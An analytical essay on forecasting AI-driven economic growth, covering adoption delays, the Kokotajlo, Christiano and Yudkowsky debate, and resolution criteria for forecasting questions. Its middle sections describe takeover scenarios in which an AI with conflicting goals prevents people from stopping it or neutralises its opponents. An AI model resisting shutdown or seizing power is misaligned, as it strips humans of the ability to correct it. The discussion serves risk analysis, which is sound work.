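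Even if robots do become that capable, the economy still has to build them. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online series, argues that growth would then depend on how fast physical capital could reproduce itself, and estimates that rate from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. The delay would therefore be short only if construction, as well as software progress, were fast.

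### From a capability date to a growth date

To turn a capability date into a growth date, a forecaster first has to state which tasks AI can do, at what price and on what scale. The forecaster then has to estimate how quickly firms would hand those tasks to AI, and how much growth would result. Adding a fixed number of years to the capability date would miss the effect of weak links.

The table shows the first year in which growth would exceed 30% if firms handed over 90% of all tasks to AI at an even pace and nothing else grew.

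| Years to hand over 90% of tasks | Workers move, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, elasticity 0.3 | Workers stay idle, elasticity 0.5 | Workers stay idle, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| 20 | Year 16 | Year 18 | Year 19 | Never |
| 40 | Year 38 | Year 40 | Never | Never |

Suppose AI becomes able to do 90% of tasks affordably at the start of 2035. If firms need ten years to hand those tasks over, growth first exceeds 30% between 2038 and 2044. If they need 20 years, growth first passes 30% between 2050 and 2053, or never. As long as workers can move, the length of the handover matters more here than the elasticity. Lengthening the handover from 10 to 20 years delays reaching the threshold by 11 or 12 years, whereas lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 delays it by two or three.

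An annual growth figure can't be published until the year is over, and a definition that requires three or four years of fast growth adds to the delay. Forecasters should therefore state whether their date is when fast growth begins, when it has lasted long enough to meet the definition, or when a statistical office reports it.

Adding the median delay to the median capability date can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI becomes capable enough in 2030, a 40% chance in 2040 and a 30% chance that it never does. If it does, there is a 25% chance that growth reaches the threshold 5 years later, a 40% chance that it takes 15 years and a 35% chance that it never happens. The median capability date is 2040 and the median delay is 15 years, which add up to 2055. But the chance that growth reaches the threshold by then is only 0.70 × 0.65, or 45.5%, and it doesn't rise after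 that.

The example treats the two dates as independent, but they probably aren't. In Davidson's model, takeoff tends to be shorter when AI that can do all cognitive tasks is easier to develop, so early capability and fast progress tend to occur together. Early capability could also mean a longer wait for robots, power stations and new laws, since people would have had less time to prepare them. A forecaster can allow for both effects by estimating the delay separately for each capability date.

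## Whether AI could take control before GDP accelerates

The delay between AI capability and measured growth would matter most if people lost control of AI during it. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that this could well happen. He thinks people who worry about AI risk should forecast the point of no return, the time after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. It might come when a developer deploys a dangerous system or finishes training one, or years earlier, if weaker AI had already set events on a bad course. The point of no return would probably be a gradual loss of influence.

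### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo expects faster growth to be an effect of AI, because he doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could speed up the world economy within twenty years. A point of no return caused by AI would be an effect of AI too. But he argues that each effect requires its own set of AI skills and would occur some time after AI acquires them. Anyone who expects both to happen at about the same time has to show that the skills are closely related and that the delays are similar.

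These invented dates show how the order can vary.

| Case | AI has the skills for fast growth | Growth rises | AI has the skills to take control | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same skills, slow adoption | 2035 | 2043 | 2035 | 2037 |
| Economic skills first, quick adoption | 2030 | 2035 | 2038 | 2039 |
| Economic skills first, slow adoption | 2030 | 2042 | 2038 | 2039 |

In the last case, AI that could transform the economy exists eight years before AI that could take control, yet growth still rises too late to serve as a warning. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Barnett adds that technological revolutions have generally come before the productivity growth they caused.

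In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues only that the point of no return and faster growth are loosely connected, and he accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. In his later review of the essay, he writes that the point of no return will probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in cases where it does. The argument about separate delays supports the loose connection well, but it doesn't establish which event is more likely to come first. That depends on the lengths of the delays, and nobody has good estimates of those.

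He also suggests that growth is a poor guide whether AI gains the important skills at about the same time or at different times. If it gains them together, it could go from being of little use to doing everything well so quickly that growth would rise only after the point of no return. If it gains them at different times, the skills for growth could come before or after the skills for taking control. But skills gained together could still improve slowly. AI could spend years doing everything badly and at great expense, and growth might rise somewhat during that time.

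### Ways to lose control before growth rises

Taking political or military power may require far fewer AI systems than accelerating economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many people's jobs more cheaply than they can. A political faction could rely on a single very capable system, even one that cost a million dollars a day to run. Growth also takes time because firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established companies. Wars can be quicker, and Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

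An AI whose goals conflicted with people's might only need to keep them from stopping it, rather than seize power, because its position would improve with time. Kokotajlo thought in 2020 that this might be easy, because the people calling for stronger safeguards were a small group whom many respected figures already considered too worried. This becomes less plausible as more people in government and industry take the risk seriously. A company or government that dismissed the risk could also cause the same outcome by using AI with no goals of its own to win the argument over safety.

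Several of his other scenarios don't involve a takeover by AI:

- Rival superpowers keep their best AI research secret, so technology that could raise growth never reaches the market.
- AI persuasion tools damage public judgement so badly that people can no longer agree on how to make AI safe or govern it.
- Someone causes a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kokotajlo says dozens of actors could already do this, but none could accelerate world growth.
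- AI speeds up research so much that, by the time the first growth-raising inventions are in wide use, researchers have already created something far more dangerous.

He argues that having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth rises. If there were five, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 41%. But many of them depend on the economy adopting AI slowly. If they all tended to happen together, the chance could be much closer to 10%.

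Kokotajlo considers the objection that growth could come first because there are more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return. He replies that faster growth might require AI to automate 30% of human tasks, and that AI able to do so many things might also be able to cause a point of no return.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough idea of how much that level of automation would affect GDP. If 30% of tasks became free, the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would roughly double. If this happened over ten years, automation alone would produce growth of 7.4% a year, and over twenty years 3.6%. So if Kokotajlo's figure is right, a 6% growth threshold might give some warning, but a 30% threshold would give none.

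### The European empires

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans from forts and harbours along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution is 1760, and world growth rose strongly only around 1850. Nobody in the year 1000 could have known which cultures would come to dominate the world, but Kokotajlo thinks this was fairly clear by 1700, and that people outside Europe could by then do little to change it.

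Christiano once described slow takeoff as being like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo infers that even in a slow takeoff, changes as large as the colonial conquests could happen before growth noticeably rose.

He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. Other historical cases might fit AI better, and the analogy has no clear counterpart to an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. The internet and the large technology companies might be the modern counterpart of the European ships, in which case the process is already under way.

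The claim that growth hadn't yet risen by 1700 is also open to dispute. The critic who pointed to Britain's fast population growth also gave world figures, which show population growth doubling from 0.09% a year in 1000–1500 to 0.18% in 1500–1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought, but replied that an observer could not have recognised faster growth until about 1700, and that the point of no return had already passed by then.

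The data may be too poor to settle this, because nobody can be confident about what counted as normal growth before 1700. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* reports that the Maddison Project, a widely used collection of historical GDP estimates, takes all its figures for the year 1 from a single paper. That paper had only one wheat price for Roman Egypt between the mid-first and mid-second centuries.

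The example still shows that power can shift greatly before economic growth makes the shift obvious. Europe gained much of its power from ships and navigation, whereas the later rise in growth depended on steam engines and factories. This fits Kokotajlo's point that gaining power and accelerating growth can require different capabilities. But the example is weak evidence about a technology that improves at war, politics and production at once, as AI might.

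### Christiano's case for an early warning

Christiano expects AI to improve in that more general way. In "Takeoff Speeds", he argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build very powerful AI, which could raise world output by, say, 50% in a year, even if it didn't double it. He thought years would probably pass between the two. He also considered output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

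He argues from the incentives to invest in AI. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have justified spending half as much on AI that would merely transform the world, because that AI would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. The same applies to war, since a rival could have bought a large military advantage sooner and used it. If investors and governments take such opportunities as they arise, no project can go straight from an ordinary economy to complete dominance.

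Christiano also disputes that the delay before growth will stay long, because he expects AI to be faster to deploy as it becomes more powerful. Kokotajlo's review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* recounts Christiano saying in conversation that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation and speed up the economy before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind.

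The investment argument is strongest when companies can sell what they build. If a government keeps its AI for military use, weaker versions would still come first and military power could still increase gradually, but very little of that increase might show up in GDP. So even if Christiano is right that AI's power will grow smoothly, he could be wrong to expect that growth to be visible in GDP.

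### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI for decades, made a similar objection in a debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year, which he considered roughly normal, until AI suddenly killed everyone. On this view, no growth threshold would be met before the disaster.

He gave regulation as one reason. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and spend most of the remaining time getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. Governments could already raise output enormously by allowing more migration and house building but don't, and he saw no reason to think they would let AI build the houses. In his example, a company develops AI that can drive a car properly, but the same technology ends the world a few years before regulators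 would have approved the car. He expected AI to transform the economy only once it was powerful enough to get around such obstacles, and by then it would be too late.

Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips. He agreed that some governments might forbid this, but thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that every developed country rejects open borders, so governments can all make the same choice without coordinating.

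Regulation could plausibly keep growth below 30%, but it probably couldn't stop AI from affecting GDP at all. Companies are already building data centres on a scale that shows up in US growth. Yudkowsky allowed that very large AI spending could raise world output by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An extra $500 billion would be only 0.4% of world output at market exchange rates, so the disagreement is over whether the effect will become large before AI could take control.

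Yudkowsky's other reason is that smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, it has grown about 22,000-fold. He thinks AI that can improve itself may behave similarly. He also compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have had far less than a tenth of our impact on the world.

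Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because evolution didn't select them for usefulness. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find profitable versions at every stage. This is a good reason to expect smoother progress than evolution produced, but it doesn't show how smooth progress will be.

Christiano did, however, think an abrupt takeoff very likely if, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. Restrictions could therefore produce the sudden change that Yudkowsky expects, even if the technology improved gradually.

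### What would favour each side

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet that would distinguish between their views. Christiano proposed betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before AI caused a catastrophe, and he thought it very likely would. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth due to recovery from the pandemic. He said 10% growth clearly caused by AI would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, though his own didn't rule it out. The bet is difficult to make because Yudkowsky could win only once the world had ended, whereas Christiano could win at any time before then.

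Other evidence could arrive sooner.

| Observation | Whose view it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises world growth to 10% while people remain in control | Christiano | Growth rose before the point of no return |
| AI revenue climbs steadily into the trillions across many industries | Christiano | Weaker AI earned large profits first |
| Regulators keep capable AI products off the market for years | Yudkowsky | AI is improving faster than the economy can use it |
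| AI suddenly surpasses specialists in a field where companies had already invested heavily | Yudkowsky | Heavy investment didn't make progress smooth |
| Governments keep the most capable AI for their own use | Kokotajlo | Power can grow without adding much to output |

Events up to late 2026 don't settle the dispute. AI has improved greatly, yet world growth is still close to its average since 1900. So growth is a poor measure of what AI can currently do, as Kokotajlo argued.

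However, Christiano's view also allows for a period of normal growth while AI is still a tiny part of the economy, so both sides would expect slow growth today.

Growth forecasts count against believing both that takeoff will be slow and that extremely powerful AI will arrive very soon. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2030. For the takeoff to be slow, output has to double over an earlier four-year period, and the latest possible one is 2026–2029. If growth matches the IMF's forecasts of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, it would have to average 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. If such powerful AI does arrive by 2030, there will probably be little warning from GDP.

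AI revenue gives Christiano's side some support. Suppose an abrupt takeoff would begin when yearly AI revenue was somewhere between $1 billion and $10 trillion, with each tenfold increase equally likely to contain the starting point. Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $164 billion for American AI services in 2025 is more than halfway along that range on a logarithmic scale. If slow takeoff was certain to get this far, someone who started with even odds on slow and abrupt takeoff should now give slow takeoff a 69% chance.

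But this calculation depends on what the person expected from an abrupt takeoff. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI companions could become a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years without AI reaching the dangerous threshold. Someone who already expected revenue on that scale would learn little from seeing it. Revenue in the trillions would be harder to reconcile with his view, because he thought regulation would prevent AI from earning that much in most industries.

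### Growth as an alarm

Even if Christiano is right, a growth threshold would give a late warning. In the earlier example, where AI output triples each year and human output stays constant, growth first reaches the 30% threshold in the year that ends with AI producing as much as all people combined. By the time statisticians publish that year's growth figure, total output is already doubling within a year.

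A growth threshold can date an economic transformation, but it should not be relied on to warn of loss of control. If AI clearly raised world growth to 10%, that would be a strong reason to worry, but growth of 3% is not reassuring.

Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn, whether AI systems differ from one another, whether progress is spread across many projects, how widely people are concerned about AI, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are hard to measure, but he would rather make a relevant definition more precise than use a precise one that leaves out the important conditions.

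In one of his scenarios, a government takes over a country's main computing centres and builds AI that matches human intelligence but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon gets past the point of no return by neutralising its opponents. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy at first, so world output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, although people had little warning.

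Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI projects a significantly better proxy than world output. Share prices can respond to profits that investors expect years later, so they may be an earlier indicator. But a secret government project has no share price, and prices can also rise for other reasons. Yudkowsky pointed out that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin soared without much effect on housing or steel production.

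In a discussion of *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, someone asks which measures would have shown computers replacing typists. For loss of control, the equivalent measures would include how much AI research AI systems do, how well they perform at hacking and persuasion, and how often they act against instructions. All of these can be measured before the economy changes. The post also points out that rules which keep AI out of housing or medicine probably wouldn't keep it out of AI safety research. A period of very capable AI and ordinary growth could therefore be useful for safety research as well as dangerous, if people recognised it in time.

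## Writing a forecasting question that can be resolved

A growth threshold becomes a forecasting question once it has resolution criteria, which specify the rules, data source and date for settling it. The criteria should be clear enough that two people who disagree about AI can agree in advance on how any set of growth figures would resolve the question. Several questions on popular forecasting sites have gaps in their criteria that would make such agreement difficult.

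### Questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction". In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), users estimate the chance that world output will grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. The question by nostramus that quotes Cotra's definition concerns the gap between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the first year in which world output is 25% above every previous year. The gap is negative if the growth comes first. Metaculus' essay *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains that this question applies only if both events happen. A community prediction of a short gap therefore doesn't mean that forecasters are confident AGI will produce such growth.

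Metaculus has questions on growth after AGI (*Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual*, 2024) and on the date of transformative AI (*When will we have transformative AI?*, 2023). Its *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) uses Christiano's doubling test, and its *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) compares output with its earlier peak. Barnett's Manifold markets, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, also compare output with its earlier peak, and differ from one another only in their deadlines.

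The ranges in brackets run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The February 2026 figures come from a copy on Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI.

| Question | Community figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | October 2025 |
| Years from AGI to output 25% above its peak | 4.1 (−1.2 to 16.4) | February 2026 |
| Average yearly growth five years after AGI | 9.4% (3.9–23.3%) | June 2025 |
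| Date of transformative AI | May 2040 | February 2026 |
| First year above 130% of the earlier peak | October 2059 (August 2038 to 2134) | February 2026 |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | 57% | October 2025 |
| Manifold, 30% growth before 2027 | 3% | July 2025 |
| Manifold, 30% growth before 2035 | 25% | May 2025 |
| Manifold, 30% growth before 2043 | 45% | July 2025 |

These figures don't fit together well. The median date for transformative AI is almost 20 years before the median date for growth above 30%, so Metaculus forecasters as a group don't seem to treat the two as the same event. The 2059 median for growth above 30% implies a better than even chance of such growth this century, but the page for Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020) lists a forecast of the fastest yearly growth this century with a median of 11.2% and only about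 a one-in-four chance of more than 30%.

Forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus also differ. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between the economist Bryan Caplan and Barnett on whether world output will exceed 130% of its earlier peak by the start of 2043. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Barnett a 15% chance in September 2025, two months after those on Manifold gave essentially the same event a 45% chance. Only 43 people had forecast the Caplan bet on Metaculus, and 32 had forecast growth after AGI, so a difference between two figures may just reflect who answered.

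### Output, prices and growth rates

Barnett's markets don't specify how to convert currencies. A question about output per person also has to specify who counts as a person. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager about US real GDP per person, with the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill on opposite sides. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Only humans count, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

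Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024) also counts only biological humans, while a second Metaculus version includes digital ones. Dividing the same output by more people can only lower the result, but the median forecast was higher with digital humans (31,400) than without them (28,300). About 15 people answered each version. In dollars, 28,300 would be slightly above today's world average at purchasing power parity and almost double the average at market exchange rates.

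The choice between current and constant prices can matter even more. Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double* covers 2025 to 2035 and uses current prices. A doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year, which 2% real growth and 5.1% inflation would produce without AI.

A threshold in real output can still cause problems, because sources change their base years. Metaculus' *What will be the World GDP in 2028* (2018) requires an answer in trillions of 2010 dollars. Suppose a question instead had a threshold of $130 trillion, and the source moved to a base year in which prices were 15% higher. Output of $115 trillion would then appear as $132 trillion, crossing the threshold without any growth. A threshold based on a ratio avoids this problem if both years come from the same edition of the data. The ratio can still shift slightly when a source adds countries' output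 together at the base year's exchange rates, because a new base year changes each country's weight.

A question about growth must also specify the period over which growth is measured. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* copies a Metaculus question that changed in February 2019 from requiring annualised quarterly growth above 13.4% to requiring growth above 8.7% over a full year. An annualised rate is what growth would be if one quarter's pace lasted all year, so 13.4% requires a rise of only 3.2% in a quarter. In the third quarter of 2020, the US economy rebounded from the pandemic at an annualised rate above 30%, which would have met the original threshold even though output for the whole year fell.

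A user commenting on the 2035 version of *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* wrote that world output grew by only 2.6% in 2021 when measured from its earlier peak. Simple multiples can also cause confusion. Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* equates tenfold growth with an increase of 1,000%, which would be elevenfold.

Barnett's markets require only one year above the threshold, and the Moll–MacAskill bet requires only one quarter. This allows quick settlement, but a temporary spike can permanently decide the result.

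### Data sources, revisions and deadlines

Barnett accepts figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another "highly credible institution", and one qualifying figure from any of them is enough. Suppose true growth is just under 30%, and three institutions each have an independent 20% chance of reporting more than 30%. The chance that at least one will is 49%. Barnett can exclude sources he considers unreliable, but that makes the result depend on his judgement.

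ClearMarket lists a market on 2026 world growth that is more exact, because it specifies the table, row and column of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* that traders should use. If the IMF publishes no update with the figure between its October 2026 and April 2027 editions, the April edition counts. If that edition contains no figure by the end of April, the organisers choose "another credible resolution source". Naming that source in advance would be better still.

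Official figures also change after publication. The Moll–MacAskill bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a qualifying figure, and later revisions don't reopen it. If the rise is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for BEA's third estimate for that quarter. This sensibly balances speed and accuracy. Their plan for a discontinued series is weaker because it relies on a neutral arbiter they haven't chosen, and agreeing on one will be harder once $240,000 depends on the decision. Metaculus has a standing council for disputed questions, according to Longterm Wiki.

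A forecasting question needs two deadlines, one for the growth to occur and one for the statistics to be published. Under Barnett's criteria, any year before 2043 can qualify, but the market resolves negatively if "no such increase is recorded before 2043". Growth in 2042 would therefore qualify but be recorded too late, because the full-year figure can't be published until 2043. The Moll–MacAskill bet avoids this problem by making the last quarter of 2033 eligible and allowing time for BEA's first estimate in early 2034.

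The Metaculus question on growth five years after AGI has a tighter deadline. It resolves at the start of 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by about the end of 2030 for five years to pass. Its title could also mean either average growth over the five years or growth in the fifth year. If annual growth were 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and then 40%, the compound average would be 14.9%, far below the fifth year's 40%.

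A question also needs a rule for how it resolves if none of the events it describes happens. Metaculus plans to resolve its question on Christiano's doubling test in 2050, when the world economy may not have doubled in either one year or four. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) omits the one-year doubling, and forecasters gave a four-year doubling before 2050 a 43% chance. On the same day, the doubling-test question stood at 57%, even though a four-year doubling that comes before a one-year doubling cannot be more likely than a four-year doubling of any kind. The figures are consistent only if forecasters on the doubling-test question ignored futures with no doubling. In that case, the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 would be about 25% (0.43 × 0.57).

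### Questions that mention AI

Manifold's market on nominal GDP has "AGI cause" in its title, but its criteria only compare two GDP figures, so it could resolve positively without AGI. Manifold's *Will we have near-complete automation of the world economy before 2030?* does test machines' contribution. It resolves positively if at least one "authoritative economic analysis" or good academic article provides strong evidence that machines or their owners account for 90% of world output, even if other sources disagree.

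Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* includes any highly developed country with more than two million people, so whoever resolves it might have to decide whether growth came from AI or from something else, such as an oil boom or a recovery from war. The Moll–MacAskill bet has "AI-Driven" in its title, but growth from any cause counts. Ignoring the cause is reasonable when the threshold is 15% growth above the earlier peak in an economy as large as that of the United States. At a lower threshold, the writer could ask two questions, one about growth and one about whether a panel of economists, chosen in advance, attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The growth question could then be resolved even if the panel never agreed.

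Questions that start counting when AGI arrives have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how AGI is defined. The 2022 Metaculus essay compares two definitions used on the site. One requires a good score on a school maths test and skill at an old video game, among other things, while the stricter one includes assembling something like a model car. The median forecast at the time was 2042 for the first definition and 2055 for the stricter one. Even the stricter definition may be too easy to meet. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's author wouldn't consider the first system that met this definition to be AGI.

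Manifold's *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double* starts its ten-year period with a "widely recognized, public declaration" that an AI has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. These two events could happen decades apart. The starting date can also reverse the answer to the 15-year question. Suppose AI meets the written definition in 2030, can do most human work by 2042, and pushes world growth past 30% in 2050. That growth falls within 15 years of 2042 but not of 2030.

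### Catastrophes and worthless winnings

People may also have poor reasons to forecast honestly. Suppose a trader thinks growth of 30% has a 40% chance, but expects everyone to be so rich afterwards that an extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her. She considers buying a share that pays $1 if the growth happens. At a price of p dollars, her expected gain and loss balance when

0.40 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.60 × p

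which gives a price of about 6 cents. If every trader reasoned as she does, the market would show a 6% chance of something they all considered 40% likely.

Prices can also be too high. With the 2027 version of *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* priced at 3%, a trader who was certain it wouldn't could earn only about 3% after waiting a year and a half. Few people would tie up their money for that, so the price may stay above zero even if almost everyone thinks the event is impossible.

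Bettors have tried to protect the value of their stakes. Moll and MacAskill adjust theirs for consumer prices. Caplan and Barnett tie theirs to a fixed investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, where the money might be especially valuable if growth were explosive.

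None of these arrangements pays anyone after a catastrophe, and Caplan's bet is cancelled if either man dies. To address this, the sceptic can pay at the start and receive a larger sum back if the event hasn't happened by the deadline. If the event has a 20% chance of happening, a fair repayment for $100 would be $125 before interest. The sceptic then has to trust the other person to repay, perhaps decades later.

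Scores on a forecasting site have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of explosive growth, with half of those cases ending in catastrophe before anyone resolves the question. She also believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe without explosive growth. The site will score her in only 80% of futures. Explosive growth occurs in 12.5% of those, so she maximizes her expected score by forecasting 12.5%, although she believes the chance is 20%. Resolving the question as soon as official figures show the growth reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it.

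*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* focuses on "reciprocal scoring", in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. Organisers can score these predictions without waiting for the event, so the method can be used even for events that nobody would survive. However, a forecaster who thinks the whole group is wrong can get a better score by predicting the group's answer than by giving the answer they believe is right.

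### A complete question

Manifold's market on US nominal GDP doubling by 2035 has a clear source and uses the first annual estimate for 2035. Its main faults are that inflation can satisfy the criteria and that the criteria don't test AI's influence, although the title implies they do. The version below, "Will world output double within four years by 2040?", uses world output instead of US output and adjusts for inflation. Its four-year limit requires growth too fast for an ordinary boom to explain.

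| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Output | World real GDP, with countries weighted at purchasing power parity |
| Prices | Multiply the IMF's yearly real growth factors to make an index, so no base year is needed |
| Threshold | In some year T, the index is at least twice its highest value in any year up to T − 4 |
| Eligible years | T can be any year from 2030 to 2040 |
| Source | The April *World Economic Outlook* in the year after T, with all growth rates from that edition |
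| Revisions | If the ratio is between 1.9 and 2.1, the next April edition decides; later revisions don't count |
| Cause | Any cause counts |
| Missing data | If the IMF publishes nothing by 30 June, use the World Bank's figures; if those are missing on 31 December, use the median estimate of three economists chosen before the question opens |
| Settlement | Yes as soon as a year qualifies; No if none has qualified once the figures for 2040 are settled |
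| Catastrophe | If nobody has settled the question by the end of 2043, it is void and all stakes are returned |

Three invented series show how the rules work. In each, output grows by 3% a year until it reaches 100 in 2030.

| Year | Rebound | One-year spike | Lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2031 | 60 | 103 | 106 |
| 2032 | 84 | 139 | 119 |
| 2033 | 105 | 111 | 140 |
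| 2034 | 121 | 115 | 171 |
| 2035 | 124 | 118 | 209 |
| 2036 | 128 | 122 | 254 |

In the rebound, output more than doubles between 2031 and 2035, but in 2035 it is only 1.24 times its earlier peak. In the spike, output rises by 35% in 2032 and falls by 20% the next year, and it never comes close to doubling. In the lasting acceleration, growth rises to 22% a year and stays there. Output in 2035 is 1.97 times its 2031 level, close enough to doubling that resolution waits for the next edition. Output in 2036 is 2.14 times its 2032 level, so the question resolves positively in April 2037.

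Other rules give different answers for the same series.

| Rule | Rebound | One-year spike | Lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% in a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output above 130% of its earlier peak | No | Yes | No |
| Doubling in four years, ignoring earlier peaks | Yes | No | Yes |
| The complete question | No | No | Yes |

The complete question would resolve later than Barnett's rule in a sudden boom. If growth jumped from 3% to 35% and stayed there, Barnett's rule would be met in the first year, but output wouldn't reach twice its level of four years earlier until the third. A one-year spike could still satisfy the complete question, but growth that year would have to be about 83% if it were 3% in the other three years.

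## Recognising a lasting rise in growth as it happens

An annual growth figure appears only after the year has ended, and statisticians revise it for years afterwards. The delay and revisions matter a great deal to anyone trying to judge whether a rise in world growth from 3% to 4% or 5% will last, though they would hardly matter if growth jumped to 30%.

### When the figures appear and how much they change

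The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an "advance" estimate of US GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, then second and third estimates at about 60 and 90 days (BEA 2026). It updates the figures again every autumn, and about every five years it makes a larger revision that can also change definitions. The IMF publishes its main world figures in April and October. The timetable for 2030 growth would look roughly like this.

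| Date | What appears |
|---|---|
| End of January 2031 | First US estimate for the last quarter of 2030, and so for the whole year |
| End of March 2031 | Third US estimate for that quarter |
| April 2031 | The IMF's world figure, partly based on estimates for countries that report late |
| September 2031 | BEA's annual update |
| Over the following years | Further annual updates and a comprehensive revision |

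The first revisions are usually small. Between 2000 and 2024, the advance and third estimates of annualised quarterly growth differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, and BEA reports that the gap has more than halved since 2010–2014. Later revisions are larger. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, found that advance estimates of quarterly growth for 1999–2022 differed from the latest ones by an average of 1.21 points. Upward and downward revisions cancelled out, and their standard deviation was 1.56 points. So if BEA first reports growth of 5%, its eventual figure has about a 90% chance of being between 2.4% and 7.6%.

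Annual figures are much more reliable than quarterly ones, because errors in one quarter often offset errors in another. The annual estimate BEA completes each March differed from the latest estimate by only 0.37 percentage points on average. At market exchange rates, a US revision of that size would change estimated world growth by about 0.1 points.

Early estimates have sometimes erred more in one direction than the other. *Reliability of GDP and Related NIPA Estimates*, an official study from January 2002, found an average revision of roughly 0.4 points even after upward and downward changes offset each other.

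Revisions are largest for investment in equipment and intellectual property (including software), where an AI boom would probably show up first. According to Fixler and colleagues, the advance estimate of growth in this investment was off by an average of 4.72 percentage points. Early reports of an AI investment boom therefore deserve more caution than early reports of GDP growth.

Analysts can also check GDP against gross domestic income, which adds up what people and companies earn from production and should equal GDP in theory. The comparison is useful because BEA compiles the two from largely different sources. Fixler and colleagues recommend looking at the average of the two, which they call more reliable than either alone, but their own results don't clearly support this. BEA's third estimates of current-price growth differed from the latest figures by 1.26 percentage points for GDP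 and 1.41 for the average.

### How long a rise takes to stand out

Even perfect figures would leave a harder problem, which is that growth varies from year to year for ordinary reasons. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around a known mean. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5 / √n. If growth rises by d points, the rise equals two standard errors when

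d = 2 × 1.5 / √n

Solving for n gives

n = (3/d)²

A rise of 1 point therefore takes nine years to stand out, and a rise of 3 points takes one.

The formula assumes that:

- the observer knows the old mean and the standard deviation, and neither the figures nor the amount of variation changes
- growth in one year doesn't affect growth in the next
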